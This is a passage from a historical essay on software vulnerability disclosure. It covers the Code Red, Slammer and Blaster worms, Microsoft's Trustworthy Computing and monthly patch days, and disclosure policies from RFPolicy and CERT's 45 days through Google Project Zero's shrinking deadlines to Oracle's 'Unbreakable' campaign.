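Code Red, the best known of the five worms Culp named, attacked another IIS flaw that eEye had found. This time eEye did what Microsoft wanted, reporting the flaw to the company in May 2001 and waiting for the patch (PCWorld, *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*, 2001). When the patch was ready on 18 June, eEye's cofounder published the details in *All versions of Microsoft Internet Information Services, Remote buffer overflow* (Maiffret, 2001).

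Late in June eEye warned that several hacker groups had already made tools to exploit known IIS flaws, including this one. In early July the press reported that a Japanese hacker had put an IIS break-in program on a public website. The worm hit servers on the weekend of 14 July, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IIS Web Servers Hacked Over the Weekend* (2001).

Culp was right that the patch came first and that a good deal of information about the flaw was public before the worm. But users had less than four weeks to install the patch, not a year. Richard Smith of the Privacy Foundation thought eEye's details might have helped the worm's author. He also blamed eEye for publishing a close analysis of the worm, which he said let someone build a more aggressive version within days.

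Marc Maiffret denied that eEye had helped. He said administrators needed the details to check that the patch worked and to update intrusion detection systems. He also pointed out that an almost identical worm had appeared at Sandia National Laboratories in February, four months before the advisory, and called it "a worm written without any information from eEye". That description is doubtful because the February worm used an IIS 4.0 flaw that Microsoft had patched in June 1999, apparently the same one that eEye had published with working code.

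Tim Toole, one of the administrators who found the February worm, believed that its author had a tested worm ready and adapted it when the new flaw became public. If so, the author was skilled and might have succeeded with much less detail than eEye published. An attacker can also compare a program before and after a patch to find out what changed, and Microsoft's response team later told Redmond magazine that malware writers watch its releases closely. Withholding the details would probably have delayed Code Red, but it's less likely that it would have prevented the worm.

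A delay could still have helped by giving more people time to patch. Code Red partly supports Culp's position on how much detail to publish alongside a patch. It cannot show whether publication makes vendors write patches, because Microsoft had already written this one.

### The coalition of November 2001

On 8 November 2001, at a conference it hosted in California, Microsoft announced a coalition with five security companies: Bindview, Foundstone, Guardent, @Stake and Internet Security Systems. Poulsen (2001), in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*, reports that a member's first public advisory on a flaw it had found would leave out demonstration code and any details of how to exploit the flaw. The member could publish more after 30 days. The members also planned to draft an international standard for reporting flaws, with timetables for vendors' responses.

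For Code Red, the rule would have kept eEye from publishing its details until 18 July, a few days after the worm struck. It would not have applied to the hackers who wrote their own tools.

Chris Wysopal of @Stake, better known as Weld Pond, was the plan's chief architect. He said he wanted standards "equally stringent" for vendors and researchers. Christopher Klaus, the founder of Internet Security Systems, also supported the plan. In 1994 he had offered SCO's patches as proof that full disclosure works. He now denied that the members were forming "a secret society of exploits".

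Jericho (2001), in *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue*, called Microsoft's push for responsible disclosure a publicity stunt, since researchers had already written their own disclosure policies. Jericho also contrasted the ten weeks Microsoft had taken over a Windows patch, which then made some machines crash, with the two days it took to deal with a flaw in Passport, its online login service, after a researcher published it. The comparison is limited evidence because Microsoft ran Passport itself and could switch it off, while a Windows patch had to work on millions of customers' computers.

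Elias Levy, who had recently stopped moderating Bugtraq, objected to the rules on who could see the details during the 30 days. Members could share them with law enforcement, bodies that protect infrastructure, and groups bound by enforceable secrecy agreements, which could include one another and their paying clients. "What's being created here is an information cartel," Levy said. He thought the members would look better to customers if outsiders knew less, and he doubted that they would keep anything from each other.

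Levy had his own interest in the matter, because his company, SecurityFocus, ran Bugtraq and published Poulsen's article. But the rules allowed what he described, and a company that could not afford to be a client would have had to wait. Maiffret agreed with Levy and accused the members of seeking a commercial advantage. His own company, eEye, had given its customers a similar advantage. In June he had told Bugtraq that users of eEye's protection software had been safe from the flaw behind Code Red days before anyone announced it.

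## Worms, the Gates memo and Microsoft's patch schedule, 2001–2004

When Steve Lipner came to Microsoft around the end of 1999 to run its security response team, the team had one other member. The company also set up the Secure Windows Initiative, whose two or three people were supposed to review all the code in Windows for flaws. Lipner later called this plan "completely naive" in *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* (Infosecurity Magazine). In February 2002 Microsoft stopped developing Windows for two months so that about 8,500 people could work only on security.

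### Code Red, Nimda and Gartner

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers on 19 July 2001. The worm also got into the US Departments of Defense and Justice. Microsoft bused engineers to its call center in this period because so many customers were phoning about security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. Nimda followed on 18 September, spreading through e-mail attachments, web pages and known flaws in IIS, Microsoft's web server.

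Within days John Pescatore of Gartner, which advises large companies on buying technology, told companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to IIS immediately. Bekker (2001), in *Gartner*, reports that he suggested Apache, which is free, or iPlanet. Pescatore granted that these had flaws too, but said that IIS patches arrived "almost weekly" and that installing them made IIS more expensive to own. He expected the attacks to continue until Microsoft completely rewrote IIS. The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner* (2001) pointed out that administrators had been complaining to their managers for years, but that company boards listened to Gartner.

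Researchers had pushed Microsoft to release patches quickly, and now the number of patches was a reason not to buy its software.

The Windows division reviewed its security programs and held conference calls with key customers. Microsoft also released tools that switched off unneeded parts of IIS and helped companies distribute patches. Culp's essay against "information anarchy" came out in the same weeks, and eWeek's *Redmond Should Stop Playing the Blame Game* (2001) treated it as a response to Gartner. The column made the same complaint as Schneier, that vendors treat security as a public relations problem.

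### The memo and the halt

In November and December 2001, the team building part of .NET, Microsoft's new platform for web software, stopped all other work to look for security flaws. Lipner's group began planning the same for Windows. That December a Microsoft engineer, Michael Howard, spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates and gave him a book on secure programming that Howard had co-written. Meanwhile, researchers had found a major flaw in Windows XP, months after its release.

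Gates sent his memo to all full-time employees on 15 January 2002, and The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. He made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority and wrote that when a team had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". He argued that people would not use .NET unless they trusted it. He also mentioned the terrorist attacks of September 2001, that year's computer viruses and the harm that flaws did to Microsoft's reputation.

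Gates called Microsoft's responsiveness to reports of flaws "unmatched", but he wanted far fewer flaws to report. Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC who was surprised that Microsoft was only then hearing this demand from users, who had been "loudly complaining" for some time.

Lipner described the halt to Stevenson that September, in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, about four people trained everyone who contributed to Windows, filling a 950-seat room ten times. From 1 February the teams worked on threat models, which list what a program has to protect, how an attacker could reach it, and the defense against each kind of attack. A threat model for phf, the address-lookup program from 1996, would have listed the visitors' form as a way in and running commands on the server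 as a danger. Someone would then have had to check how the program cleaned up the input.

The teams also reviewed code, attacked their own product and looked for features they could switch off or run with fewer privileges. A named developer had to sign off on each file in Windows. The teams gave top priority to the sample code Microsoft supplied to other programmers, because those programmers would copy any flaw in it into their own products.

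By the end of March the Windows developers had a list of changes to make and went back to normal development. The teams for SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products each stopped normal development for one to two months before the end of July. Lipner later remembered the Windows halt as chaotic, with the trainers "one step ahead of the developers at every turn". He thought it had been a mistake to teach every developer to attack software, since most would never be good at it.

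### Slammer

In May 2002 David Litchfield, cofounder of the British company NGSSoftware, was testing a bank's computers when he found several flaws in SQL Server 2000, Microsoft's database program. He sent Microsoft a working exploit. Litchfield recalls in *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer* that the company was "extremely responsive" and agreed that he could present the flaws at the Black Hat conference once it had a patch. Microsoft released the patch in July. In August Litchfield demonstrated the exploit, published the code and warned that a worm could follow if people did not install the patch.

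The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks. Airlines canceled flights, cash machines failed, and an emergency call center in Washington state lost its data-entry terminals.

Four days later Litchfield told Bugtraq that the worm's author had used his code as a template. The worm used the same memory addresses and had the same padding in the same place. He estimated that this had saved the author about 20 minutes, since the rest of the worm was the work of someone who could write exploits. Litchfield had a reason to prefer a low figure. Moore and colleagues found two programming mistakes in how the worm chose its targets, so its author may have needed more help than Litchfield thought. But the patch had been out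 for six months, and even a few weeks' delay would have made little difference unless people had used the time to install it.

Litchfield guessed from his firm's tests that nine in ten SQL Servers lacked the patch against the Slammer worm before it spread, and that only one in ten lacked it afterwards. Livingston (2003) wrote in *Microsofts Patch-A-Month Club* that even Microsoft had not patched all of its own servers.

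Microsoft had already finished the patch when Litchfield published the code, so publication did not speed it up. Litchfield had hoped the code would convince administrators that the flaw was critical, but by his estimate few of them acted until the worm arrived. Any pressure the code created came mainly from the damage it helped cause.

It is also uncertain how much pressure Slammer put on Microsoft. Litchfield had heard that the SQL Server team stopped work on its next version to look for flaws in the old code. He counted this among the worm's good effects, but he may have been hearing about the 2002 halt, which Lipner had described four months before Slammer. Litchfield also thought Microsoft would have improved even "without the wee nudge from Slammer".

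The worm changed how Litchfield's firm disclosed flaws. More than 100 people answered his Bugtraq post, all urging him to keep publishing sample code. Leyden (2003) reports that he decided publishing it did more good than harm. But Cooper (2005), in *Three Cheers for Disclosure*, found that the firm was waiting 90 days after a patch before releasing details.

### Blaster

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft patched a flaw that let an outsider take over Windows desktops and servers. Last Stage of Delirium (2003), the research group that found it, warned of an "enormous threat" and withheld all code and technical details.

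Robert Graham, chief scientist at Internet Security Systems, worked out in about an hour what the group had withheld. In Errata Security's *10 years of Blaster* (2013), he explains that a colleague compared the program before and after the patch and saw that Microsoft had enlarged one storage space from 32 bytes to 512. This pointed to a buffer overrun, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for, letting an attacker overwrite nearby memory and run commands. The colleague had a working exploit about three hours later. The Chinese group XFocus published an exploit on 25 July, and the Blaster worm began spreading on 11 August.

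Symantec detected more than 125,000 computers infected with Blaster, while Graham believes the total was well over 10 million. The worm contained a message telling Gates to "stop making money and fix your software". Blaster embarrassed Microsoft's new security program more than Slammer had. Slammer attacked a product built before the program began, but Lemos (2004) notes in *Security a work in progress for Microsoft* that Blaster exploited flaws the company's reviews had missed.

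eEye published the details of the Code Red flaw with the patch, and the worm came about 26 days later. Last Stage of Delirium published no details of the flaw Blaster used, and that worm also came 26 days after the patch. Litchfield had published working code for the flaw Slammer used, but that worm came six months after the patch. We can't tell from three worms by different authors how much withholding details delays an attack, but these cases give little support to Culp's hope that it would prevent many worms.

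### One patch day a month

Microsoft had normally released security bulletins on Wednesdays, skipping some weeks and adding urgent ones on other days. It released 72 in 2002, or about one every five days. On 9 October 2003 its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced that it would release patches no more than once a month, except in emergencies. *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches* (Naraine, 2003) quotes him as saying that customers felt they had to "drop everything" for each patch. Ballmer also said that attackers were using patches as blueprints and that the time between a patch and an exploit was getting shorter.

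Microsoft released its first monthly batch on 15 October 2003, with seven bulletins, five of them for critical flaws. From November, it released them on the second Tuesday of each month. According to Bekker (2003), in *Microsoft Puts Out First Monthly Security Bulletin*, the schedule let administrators plan the work in advance, gave them more time to test between releases, and let them install several patches with a single restart.

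The schedule delayed finished patches. Livingston calculated that a patch completed on 10 November 2003 would go out the next day, while one completed on 12 November would wait until 9 December. The average wait was about two weeks. Microsoft promised to release a patch early if customers were at immediate risk, but it could only do that if it knew about the attacks. An attacker who quietly used a flaw against a few targets could continue until the next patch day.

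The schedule made sense if the danger began when a patch was released, as it had with Blaster. While only the finder and Microsoft know about a flaw, waiting two more weeks for a patch adds little risk for users, and a predictable date may get the patch onto more machines before attackers have studied it. But this depends on finders staying quiet while they wait, so the schedule gave Microsoft even more reason to want coordinated disclosure. Livingston thought it was too soon to say whether customers would be safer. Administrators still had to install patches quickly. Microsoft patched another Windows flaw on its April 2004 patch day, and the Sasser worm was exploiting it by 2 May.

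### Service Pack 2 and the Security Development Lifecycle

At the same conference in October 2003, Microsoft (2003) announced changes to Windows XP that would protect computers even if their owners had not installed a patch. The changes, released in 2004 as Service Pack 2, targeted attacks through network ports (Blaster's route), e-mail, malicious websites and buffer overruns. One planned defense against overruns was to mark parts of memory as data only, so that code an attacker put there could not run.

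During the halts of 2002, Microsoft had done in a few weeks the security work that Lipner thought should happen throughout a product's development. In 2004 he presented a permanent version, the Security Development Lifecycle, to Microsoft's senior leaders. Ballmer approved it before the scheduled time was up, and it became mandatory on 1 July. It covered nearly all software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was supplied to organizations, but exempted games for very young children.

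Lipner and Howard (2005) describe the steps in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. Engineers took security training every year. Each product team got an adviser from the central security team when it started planning. The product team wrote threat models during design, which the central team considered the most valuable step.

Programmers then had to avoid a list of risky functions, such as old ones that copy text without checking its length. They ran tools that scan code for mistakes, reviewed one another's work, and used "fuzzing", feeding a program damaged input to see whether it fails. During public testing, the whole team stopped for another round of security work.

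Two to six months before release, the central team carried out a Final Security Review. The team tested risky components and checked whether flaws recently reported in similar products also affected this one. If it found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to address the cause. The review gave managers an overall judgment of the product's security instead of a pass or fail, so its strictness depended partly on them.

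Reports from outside researchers became part of this process. Howard explains in *How Do They Do It?* that for each flaw in a released product, staff recorded which tests or tools could have caught it and whether the training needed to change. Some groups at Microsoft searched Bugtraq for examples to study. Unlike SCO in 1994, Microsoft was now both patching existing products and using the reports to improve later ones.

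### Did the new methods work?

Gates claimed early success in an e-mail to customers in March 2004. He cited 40 "critical" or "important" bulletins for Windows 2000 Server and 9 for Windows Server 2003 in the first 320 days after release, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gates Makes Case for Progress by Microsoft on Security* (2004). Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, could not reproduce these figures and counted 28 and 15 instead, as Rossi reports in *Windows Server 2003 security questioned* (2004). Lemos had published another comparison in January, and eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* later reported new figures from Microsoft.

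| Count | Period after release | Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2003 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Wilcox | 320 days for Windows 2000, about a year for Server 2003 | 28 | 15 | 46% |
| Lemos | six months | 32 | 14 | 56% |
| Microsoft, 2005 | first year | 62 | 24 | 61% |

All four counts fell by roughly half or more, but the totals for Windows 2000 don't agree, partly because Microsoft had no "important" rating when Windows 2000 came out. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains that staff re-rated the old bulletins under the newer rules. That was a reasonable way to make the two sets comparable, but it meant that Microsoft was judging its own improvement.

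Jericho objected, more basically, that Microsoft had long fixed serious flaws silently in patches for other flaws. A count of bulletins would miss these, and Jericho thought the numbers meant "absolutely nothing". That goes too far, but counting bulletins is a poor way to count flaws, since a single bulletin can cover several. The counts also depend on how hard researchers look.

Other evidence avoids some of these problems. Microsoft issued only one bulletin for the new version of IIS in its first two years, after the near-weekly patches Pescatore had complained about. Litchfield, who had good reason to keep looking, wrote that more than three years passed before anyone found a major flaw in SQL Server 2005. Lipner cites fuzzing tests by the researcher Dan Kaminsky that found almost 100 bugs in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010. The new methods probably reduced the number of flaws, but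 Gates's 78 percent is not a reliable measure of how much.

### What made Microsoft change

Lipner's explanation begins with the Code Red and Nimda worms. He told Stevenson that the tools Microsoft released after them were a short-term response, and that the company then asked how it could "get ahead of this". Years later he recalled "a lot of embarrassment and a lot of customer upset". The timing supports his account. Microsoft had assigned two or three people to search Windows for flaws after about three years of published ones, but it assigned 8,500 less than five months after Nimda.

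The worms became a financial problem for Microsoft when businesses held off on buying new products because of such attacks. Executives admitted this to Lemos, and the company had little reason to invent it. Lemos reports that early signs of these delays had led Gates to start the program. The monthly schedule also came from customers. According to Microsoft's *10 years of Update Tuesdays* (2013), their most common request was about patch timing.

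Competition mattered because customers had an alternative, but the evidence concerns Apache more than Linux. Gartner told companies to consider other web servers, not other operating systems, and Apache could run on Windows. Gates's memo mentions Linux only as one of several systems where people were finding flaws.

Government buyers may have added to the pressure. The worms had reached federal departments, and Lipner said everyone at Microsoft knew about the fear of cyberattacks after September 11. He and Howard also give protecting critical infrastructure as a reason for vendors to improve. But neither describes a government customer threatening to stop buying, so pressure from government is harder to establish than the loss of business sales.

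Publishing flaws contributed less directly. Researchers' reports led to the stream of patches that Pescatore counted as a cost of owning IIS, and the worms used flaws that researchers had found. Without the threat of publication, Microsoft might have left more reported flaws unpatched, as SCO had. But Code Red, Slammer and Blaster did not depend on researchers publishing a flaw before Microsoft had fixed it. All three struck after Microsoft had released a patch, and Blaster's author did not need the finders to publish any details.

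## From researchers' notice periods to fixed deadlines, 2000–2015

When 8LGM announced SCO's flaws in 1994, it and SCO disagreed about how much notice it owed the company, and neither could point to a rule. Researchers and vendors were still arguing about notice in 2000. Some vendors complained that "we were never given a chance", and others appealed to an unwritten standard of so many days' warning. A researcher who called himself rain forest puppy wrote down a standard in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (Rain forest puppy, 2000). In it, he told Bugtraq on 12 June that he was not pushing his policy on anyone but would follow it himself from then on.

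### RFPolicy

That October, rain forest puppy (2000) announced in *RFPolicy v2.0* a new version that was "less stringent on timeframes, more stringent on communication". The policy itself, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, gave a vendor five working days to answer the finder's first e-mail, and an automatic reply did not count. The finder should publish if nobody answered, but could otherwise wait as long as seemed reasonable, provided the vendor sent news at least every five working days.

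eEye's web server flaw of June 1999 shows how this would have worked. eEye reported the flaw on a Tuesday, complained that Microsoft had stopped answering after the fifth day, and published the following Tuesday. Under RFPolicy, eEye would have had to wait for five working days of silence, which would have taken it to the end of that week. Microsoft released its patch on the Thursday.

However, the policy set no final deadline for a vendor that kept sending friendly e-mails, so the finder had to decide when to stop accepting its excuses.

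Rain forest puppy pointed out to vendors who thought five days too short that they had no right to any notice at all, so five days was a gain. He also thought it futile to announce a flaw while holding back the details, because other researchers would look for it and might not follow his policy. Once anyone published, he wanted everything published. Culp, writing at Microsoft a year later, wanted the opposite. Rain forest puppy thought finders should get credit, and perhaps free software, in return for waiting. He strongly discouraged them from asking for money, since it could look like extortion.

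The policy bound only the people who chose to use it, but a finder who linked to it in the first e-mail to a vendor in effect set the terms for the vendor too, whether or not the vendor liked them. Elias Levy and Chris Wysopal contributed to the first version, and more than 400 suggestions went into the second version.

### CERT's 45 days

CERT/CC's new rule took effect on 9 October 2000, eight days before the second version of RFPolicy. CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, instead of waiting for a patch or workaround. Luening (2000), in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*, reported that some security experts expected the change to bring more openness about flaws.

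The rule was flexible. CERT/CC could publish earlier or later if attackers were already using a flaw, if the threat was especially serious or especially trivial, or if the fix required changing an established standard. It would also tell vendors its plans and negotiate other dates "when required". It would still not publish exploits, according to Government Technology.

CERT's policy bound only CERT, but anyone could report a flaw to CERT, so any vendor could face its deadline. A slow but polite vendor could keep a finder who used RFPolicy waiting, whereas to delay CERT it had to persuade an organization that had publicly committed to a deadline.

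### The draft standard of 2002

Wysopal worked for @Stake, one of the security companies that joined Microsoft's coalition in November 2001. According to eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, discussions at the conference where Microsoft announced the coalition led him to write a draft with Steve Christey of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. They submitted it in February 2002 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

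Most of the rules in Christey and Wysopal's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2002) were for vendors. A vendor had to accept reports from people who were not its customers, acknowledge each one within seven days and credit finders who followed the process. It was then supposed to send weekly updates, look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the product and try to fix the flaw within 30 days.

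The finder should grant more time to a vendor acting in good faith. If the vendor stopped responding, the finder should bring in a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC, and could eventually publish with its help. Once a patch was out, the vendor could ask for a grace period of up to 30 days, during which the finder would withhold details that might help people write exploits.

The draft graded these duties with the words "must", "should" and "may". A vendor "must" acknowledge a report within seven days but only "should" fix the flaw within 30 days, and if it missed that date it had to give specific reasons. A vendor could therefore take half a year to patch a flaw and still comply fully, as long as it explained the delay and the finder accepted the explanation.

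Christey and Wysopal were more realistic about secrecy than Culp had been. They told vendors and customers not to assume that withholding details would prevent an exploit, because attackers could compare a program before and after the patch. Robert Graham and a colleague did this with the Blaster flaw a year and a half later.

| Text | First reply due | Time to publication | Exploit code | Exceptions |
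|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy v2.0 (2000) | 5 working days | After 5 working days of silence; otherwise the finder decides | If anyone publishes, all details come out | Finder can wait longer for a vendor that cooperates |
| CERT/CC (2000) | None set | 45 days after the first report | Never published by CERT | Earlier or later for active attacks, very serious or trivial threats, and changes to standards |
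| Christey and Wysopal (2002) | 7 days | Vendor should aim for a patch within 30 days | Held back for up to 30 days after the patch, if the vendor asks | More time for a vendor acting in good faith |

Christey (2002), in *Status of draft-christey-wysopal-vuln-disclosure-00.txt*, recalled that some researchers and administrators wanted less than the 30 days and some vendors wanted more. Ten early reviewers had sent 600 comments between them. Data could not settle the disagreement, because, as Christey (2002) admitted in *it's all about timing*, there were no good statistics on how long vendors took. The vendors had some reason to ask for more time. Microsoft needed about two months to patch the flaw that Slammer later used, even though Litchfield had no complaints about its response.

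The draft failed because of doubts about the IETF's role, not because of the number. Christey explained that many members of the IETF's security advisory group doubted that a body for technical protocols should adopt rules for "human practices". He and Wysopal withdrew the draft and looked for influential organizations to back a revised version.

### The Organization for Internet Safety

The Organization for Internet Safety, a group of security companies and software vendors that included @Stake, then took up the job. Christey, who was not a member, complained that it offered no open discussion like the IETF's.

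The group published its own draft in June 2003 and took comments for a month. *OIS Releases Vulnerability Reporting Plan* (Fisher, 2003) describes the draft as a request that researchers voluntarily keep flaws quiet and follow a strict protocol with vendors. By August researchers were attacking the guidelines, although many others welcomed them (Fisher, 2003, *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process*). The guidelines depended on researchers' consent, so it was a weakness that vendors had helped write them with little involvement from independent researchers.

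In practice, finders still set their own terms. NGSSoftware, Litchfield's firm, waited 90 days after a patch, three times the grace period in the 2002 draft. This gave customers a long time to install the patch but put no limit on how long the vendor could take to write it, because the 90 days began only when the vendor had finished.

### Ormandy and the Windows help center

In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, an engineer at Google, found a flaw in the help center of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. He reported it to Microsoft and, a few days later, published the details with working attack code on the Full-Disclosure list, copying Bugtraq (Ormandy, 2010, *Microsoft Windows Help Centre Handles Malformed Escape Sequences Incorrectly*). Microsoft issued an advisory the same day, 10 June, according to Silicon UK's *Google Engineer Exposes Microsoft Windows Bug*.

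Susan Bradley (2010), replying to Ormandy on Bugtraq, asked whether communication between him and Microsoft's response team had broken down. Ormandy answered that "this is what is called 'full disclosure'" and that he would take no more uninformed questions. Her question was a good one, because the answer would have decided the case under RFPolicy. A finder could publish if the vendor went silent but was supposed to be patient if the vendor was cooperating.

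Benjamin Franz offered a better defense on the Full-Disclosure list. Franz wrote that the issue was whether Microsoft acted on reports in time, even when nobody had given it an exploit. Ormandy suspected that attackers already knew about the flaw, and Franz asked whom silence would have protected if they did.

Franz's argument is the one Rauch made in 1999, that someone else has probably found whatever you have found. But it justifies less than Franz wanted. Even if a few attackers already knew about the flaw, Ormandy revealed it to everyone else who might attack Windows users, and gave them working code before there was a patch. Suspecting that some attackers know about a flaw is a good reason to warn users and tell them how to protect themselves, but a much weaker reason to release the attack.

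Ormandy tried to protect users by supplying an unofficial fix. Within a day, Thomas Kristensen of the security company Secunia had found it inadequate. Ormandy replied that Kristensen seemed to be right, and said he had meant the fix only as a last resort. Vendors had long complained that hurried patches are bad, and the complaint also applies to patches written by the people who find the flaws.

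### Responsible disclosure gets a new name

The following month, Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". In Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures Microsoft urges*, Microsoft's Mike Reavey explained that the old name was loaded because it labeled anyone who published before a patch as irresponsible, which drew attention to the quarrel and away from protecting customers. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) presented the change as a new way of talking about familiar concepts, and Reavey called it "the same thing as responsible disclosure, just renamed".

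In *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Microsoft's Thomlinson (2010) warned that risk to customers grows greatly without a coordinated update or tested workaround, but accepted that going public was probably best if attacks had already begun. Even then, he said, the announcement should focus on "mitigations and workarounds" and finders should coordinate it with the vendor as closely as possible (*Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws*, Visual Studio Magazine, 2010). Ormandy's post included the attack code, so it would not have met these conditions even if he was right about the attackers.

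The timing suggests that the Ormandy affair contributed to the announcement, but Microsoft said it changed the name because of the word "responsible". The change was a courtesy to researchers. According to *Visual Studio Magazine*, the main complaint of people who favored full disclosure was that software companies took too long to fix flaws, and the new name did not address that.

### Google's 90 days and Microsoft's patch day

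Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, responded to that complaint by setting a fixed deadline. It gave every vendor 90 days from its report, then published the flaw whether or not a patch was ready. The rule bound only the finder, as RFPolicy had, but the finder no longer had to judge whether a vendor was cooperating, so a vendor could not gain time by sounding cooperative.

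The deadline soon conflicted with Microsoft's monthly patch schedule. Google published a Windows flaw just before the patch day when Microsoft was due to fix it, and the two companies argued publicly about whether Google should have waited. Apple had also missed the deadline for some flaws in its software.

Microsoft had a reasonable case. Its patch days were four or five weeks apart, so the last one before a 90-day deadline came about 15 days early on average, leaving roughly 75 days to get a fix into a scheduled release. In the worst case, one patch day fell on day 56 and the next on day 91, a day after the deadline. Microsoft could have released a patch outside the schedule, but its customers had asked for the schedule.

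Google argued that if it waited for Microsoft, Apple could expect the same treatment, and the 90-day deadline would become negotiable. The two companies were arguing about whether to delay publication briefly for a patch that was nearly ready, a much smaller disagreement than the one between Culp and Schneier. Neither company disputed that the finder should tell the vendor first or that publication should eventually follow.

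In February 2015 Google relaxed its disclosure deadline without opening it to negotiation. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) quotes the new rule. If a vendor told Google before the deadline that it had scheduled a patch for a specific day within the next 14 days, Google would wait for the patch. Deadlines would also no longer fall on weekends or public holidays. Microsoft's last scheduled patch day within 104 days of a report comes, on average, about 89 days after it, so the extra two weeks made up almost exactly for the time Microsoft had been losing to its own schedule.

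Google kept the limit firm. In a Project Zero post, Willis (2020) ruled out any grace period for a flaw that a vendor expected to need more than 104 days to fix, and called the policy "simple, consistent and fair". From 2021, Google also gave users time to install patches. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, it withheld the details for 30 days after a patch, so a flaw fixed on day 83 stayed private until day 113.

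In July 2025 Google began a trial that also put pressure on vendors at the start of the 90 days. Google would name the vendor and the product within about a week of each report, without describing the flaw (Willis 2025). Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) welcomed the pressure but objected that Google is not neutral, since it benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products. A fixed deadline reduces this problem a little, because Google cannot quietly give a rival less time than other vendors, but Google still chooses whose products to search.

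### The deadline in 2026

On 13 November 2026, Google dropped the grace period and the 30 days for installing patches. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish every flaw exactly 90 days after reporting it. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Silvanovich gave AI as the reason. Language models help attackers find flaws faster, so an attacker is more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. The models also let attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Silvanovich treats the time needed as roughly zero. On that assumption, keeping the details secret after a patch does little except make users feel safe.

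The point about patches is easy to believe, since Graham and his colleague turned a patch into a working exploit in about four hours in 2003, without AI. The point about duplicate discoveries is harder to check because Silvanovich published no count of how often attackers had found the same flaws as Google. It is still plausible, as people who search the same program with similar AI models are likely to find the same bugs much more often than the random searchers in Anderson's calculation.

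Project Zero also changed its policy because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It had often exchanged several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and it no longer had time to do so. Google still tracks fixes under the new policy, but the publication date does not depend on them.

Google will publish before the deadline if the vendor asks, and may do so if someone else has already made the details public. A separate policy covers flaws that attackers are already using, and in June 2026 Project Zero gave the deadline for these as seven days. Google may also still make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. A flaw's severity does not change the deadline because, Silvanovich argued, it does not affect how likely attackers are to find the flaw.

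Google is shortening the deadline in steps because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users to unpatched flaws. Vendors might also rush to fix the flaws Google reported before more dangerous ones reported by other people, or decide that they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Even after the last step, a fixed deadline will still give vendors a reason to fix Google's reports before more dangerous ones that have no deadline.

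From 2028, Google's 30-day deadline will be shorter than the 45 days that CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still set in June 2026. It will match the figure that Christey and Wysopal proposed in 2002, but without the extensions they allowed for vendors acting in good faith. A vendor that patches once a month will then have about two weeks, on average, between a report and the last patch day before publication. When patch days are five weeks apart, some reports will reach their deadline before the next patch day.

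## Oracle and Cisco, two vendors that fought disclosure

Google and Microsoft argued over delaying publication by a few days, but both accepted that outsiders would look for flaws and eventually publish them. Oracle, the database company, was still telling its customers not to look for flaws in 2015. Cisco, the leading maker of internet routers, took a researcher to court in 2005 for giving a talk. If publication reliably changes how vendors behave, it should have changed how Oracle and Cisco behaved.

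### "Unbreakable"

In November 2001 Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, launched an advertising campaign that called its database "Unbreakable". David Litchfield and his brother Michael found 20 flaws in Oracle's software that same day, according to Vijayan's *34 flaws found in Oracle database software* (2004). David Litchfield, whose code the author of the Slammer worm later copied, published one of the flaws in December, once Oracle had a fix, and a larger batch in February. He wrote that "Oracle9i is breakable" in a paper quoted by Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Flaws Found in Oracle DB, App Server* (2002).

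Mary Ann Davidson, Oracle's chief security officer, answered that the slogan referred to fourteen independent security evaluations the database had passed and was not meant literally. She thought the slogan would force Oracle to live up to it. In The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002), Schneier said Oracle was lying. Litchfield, however, accepted Davidson's explanation and called Oracle's response speedy, given that the database ran on some sixty operating systems and Oracle had to test its patches on each one.

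### Patches that stopped only the example

Litchfield reported 34 more flaws in January and February 2004. He said Oracle told him a few months later that it had patches, but the company had still not released them when he discussed the flaws at the Black Hat conference in late July. Oracle confirmed to eWeek that the delay came from its move to a regular patch schedule.

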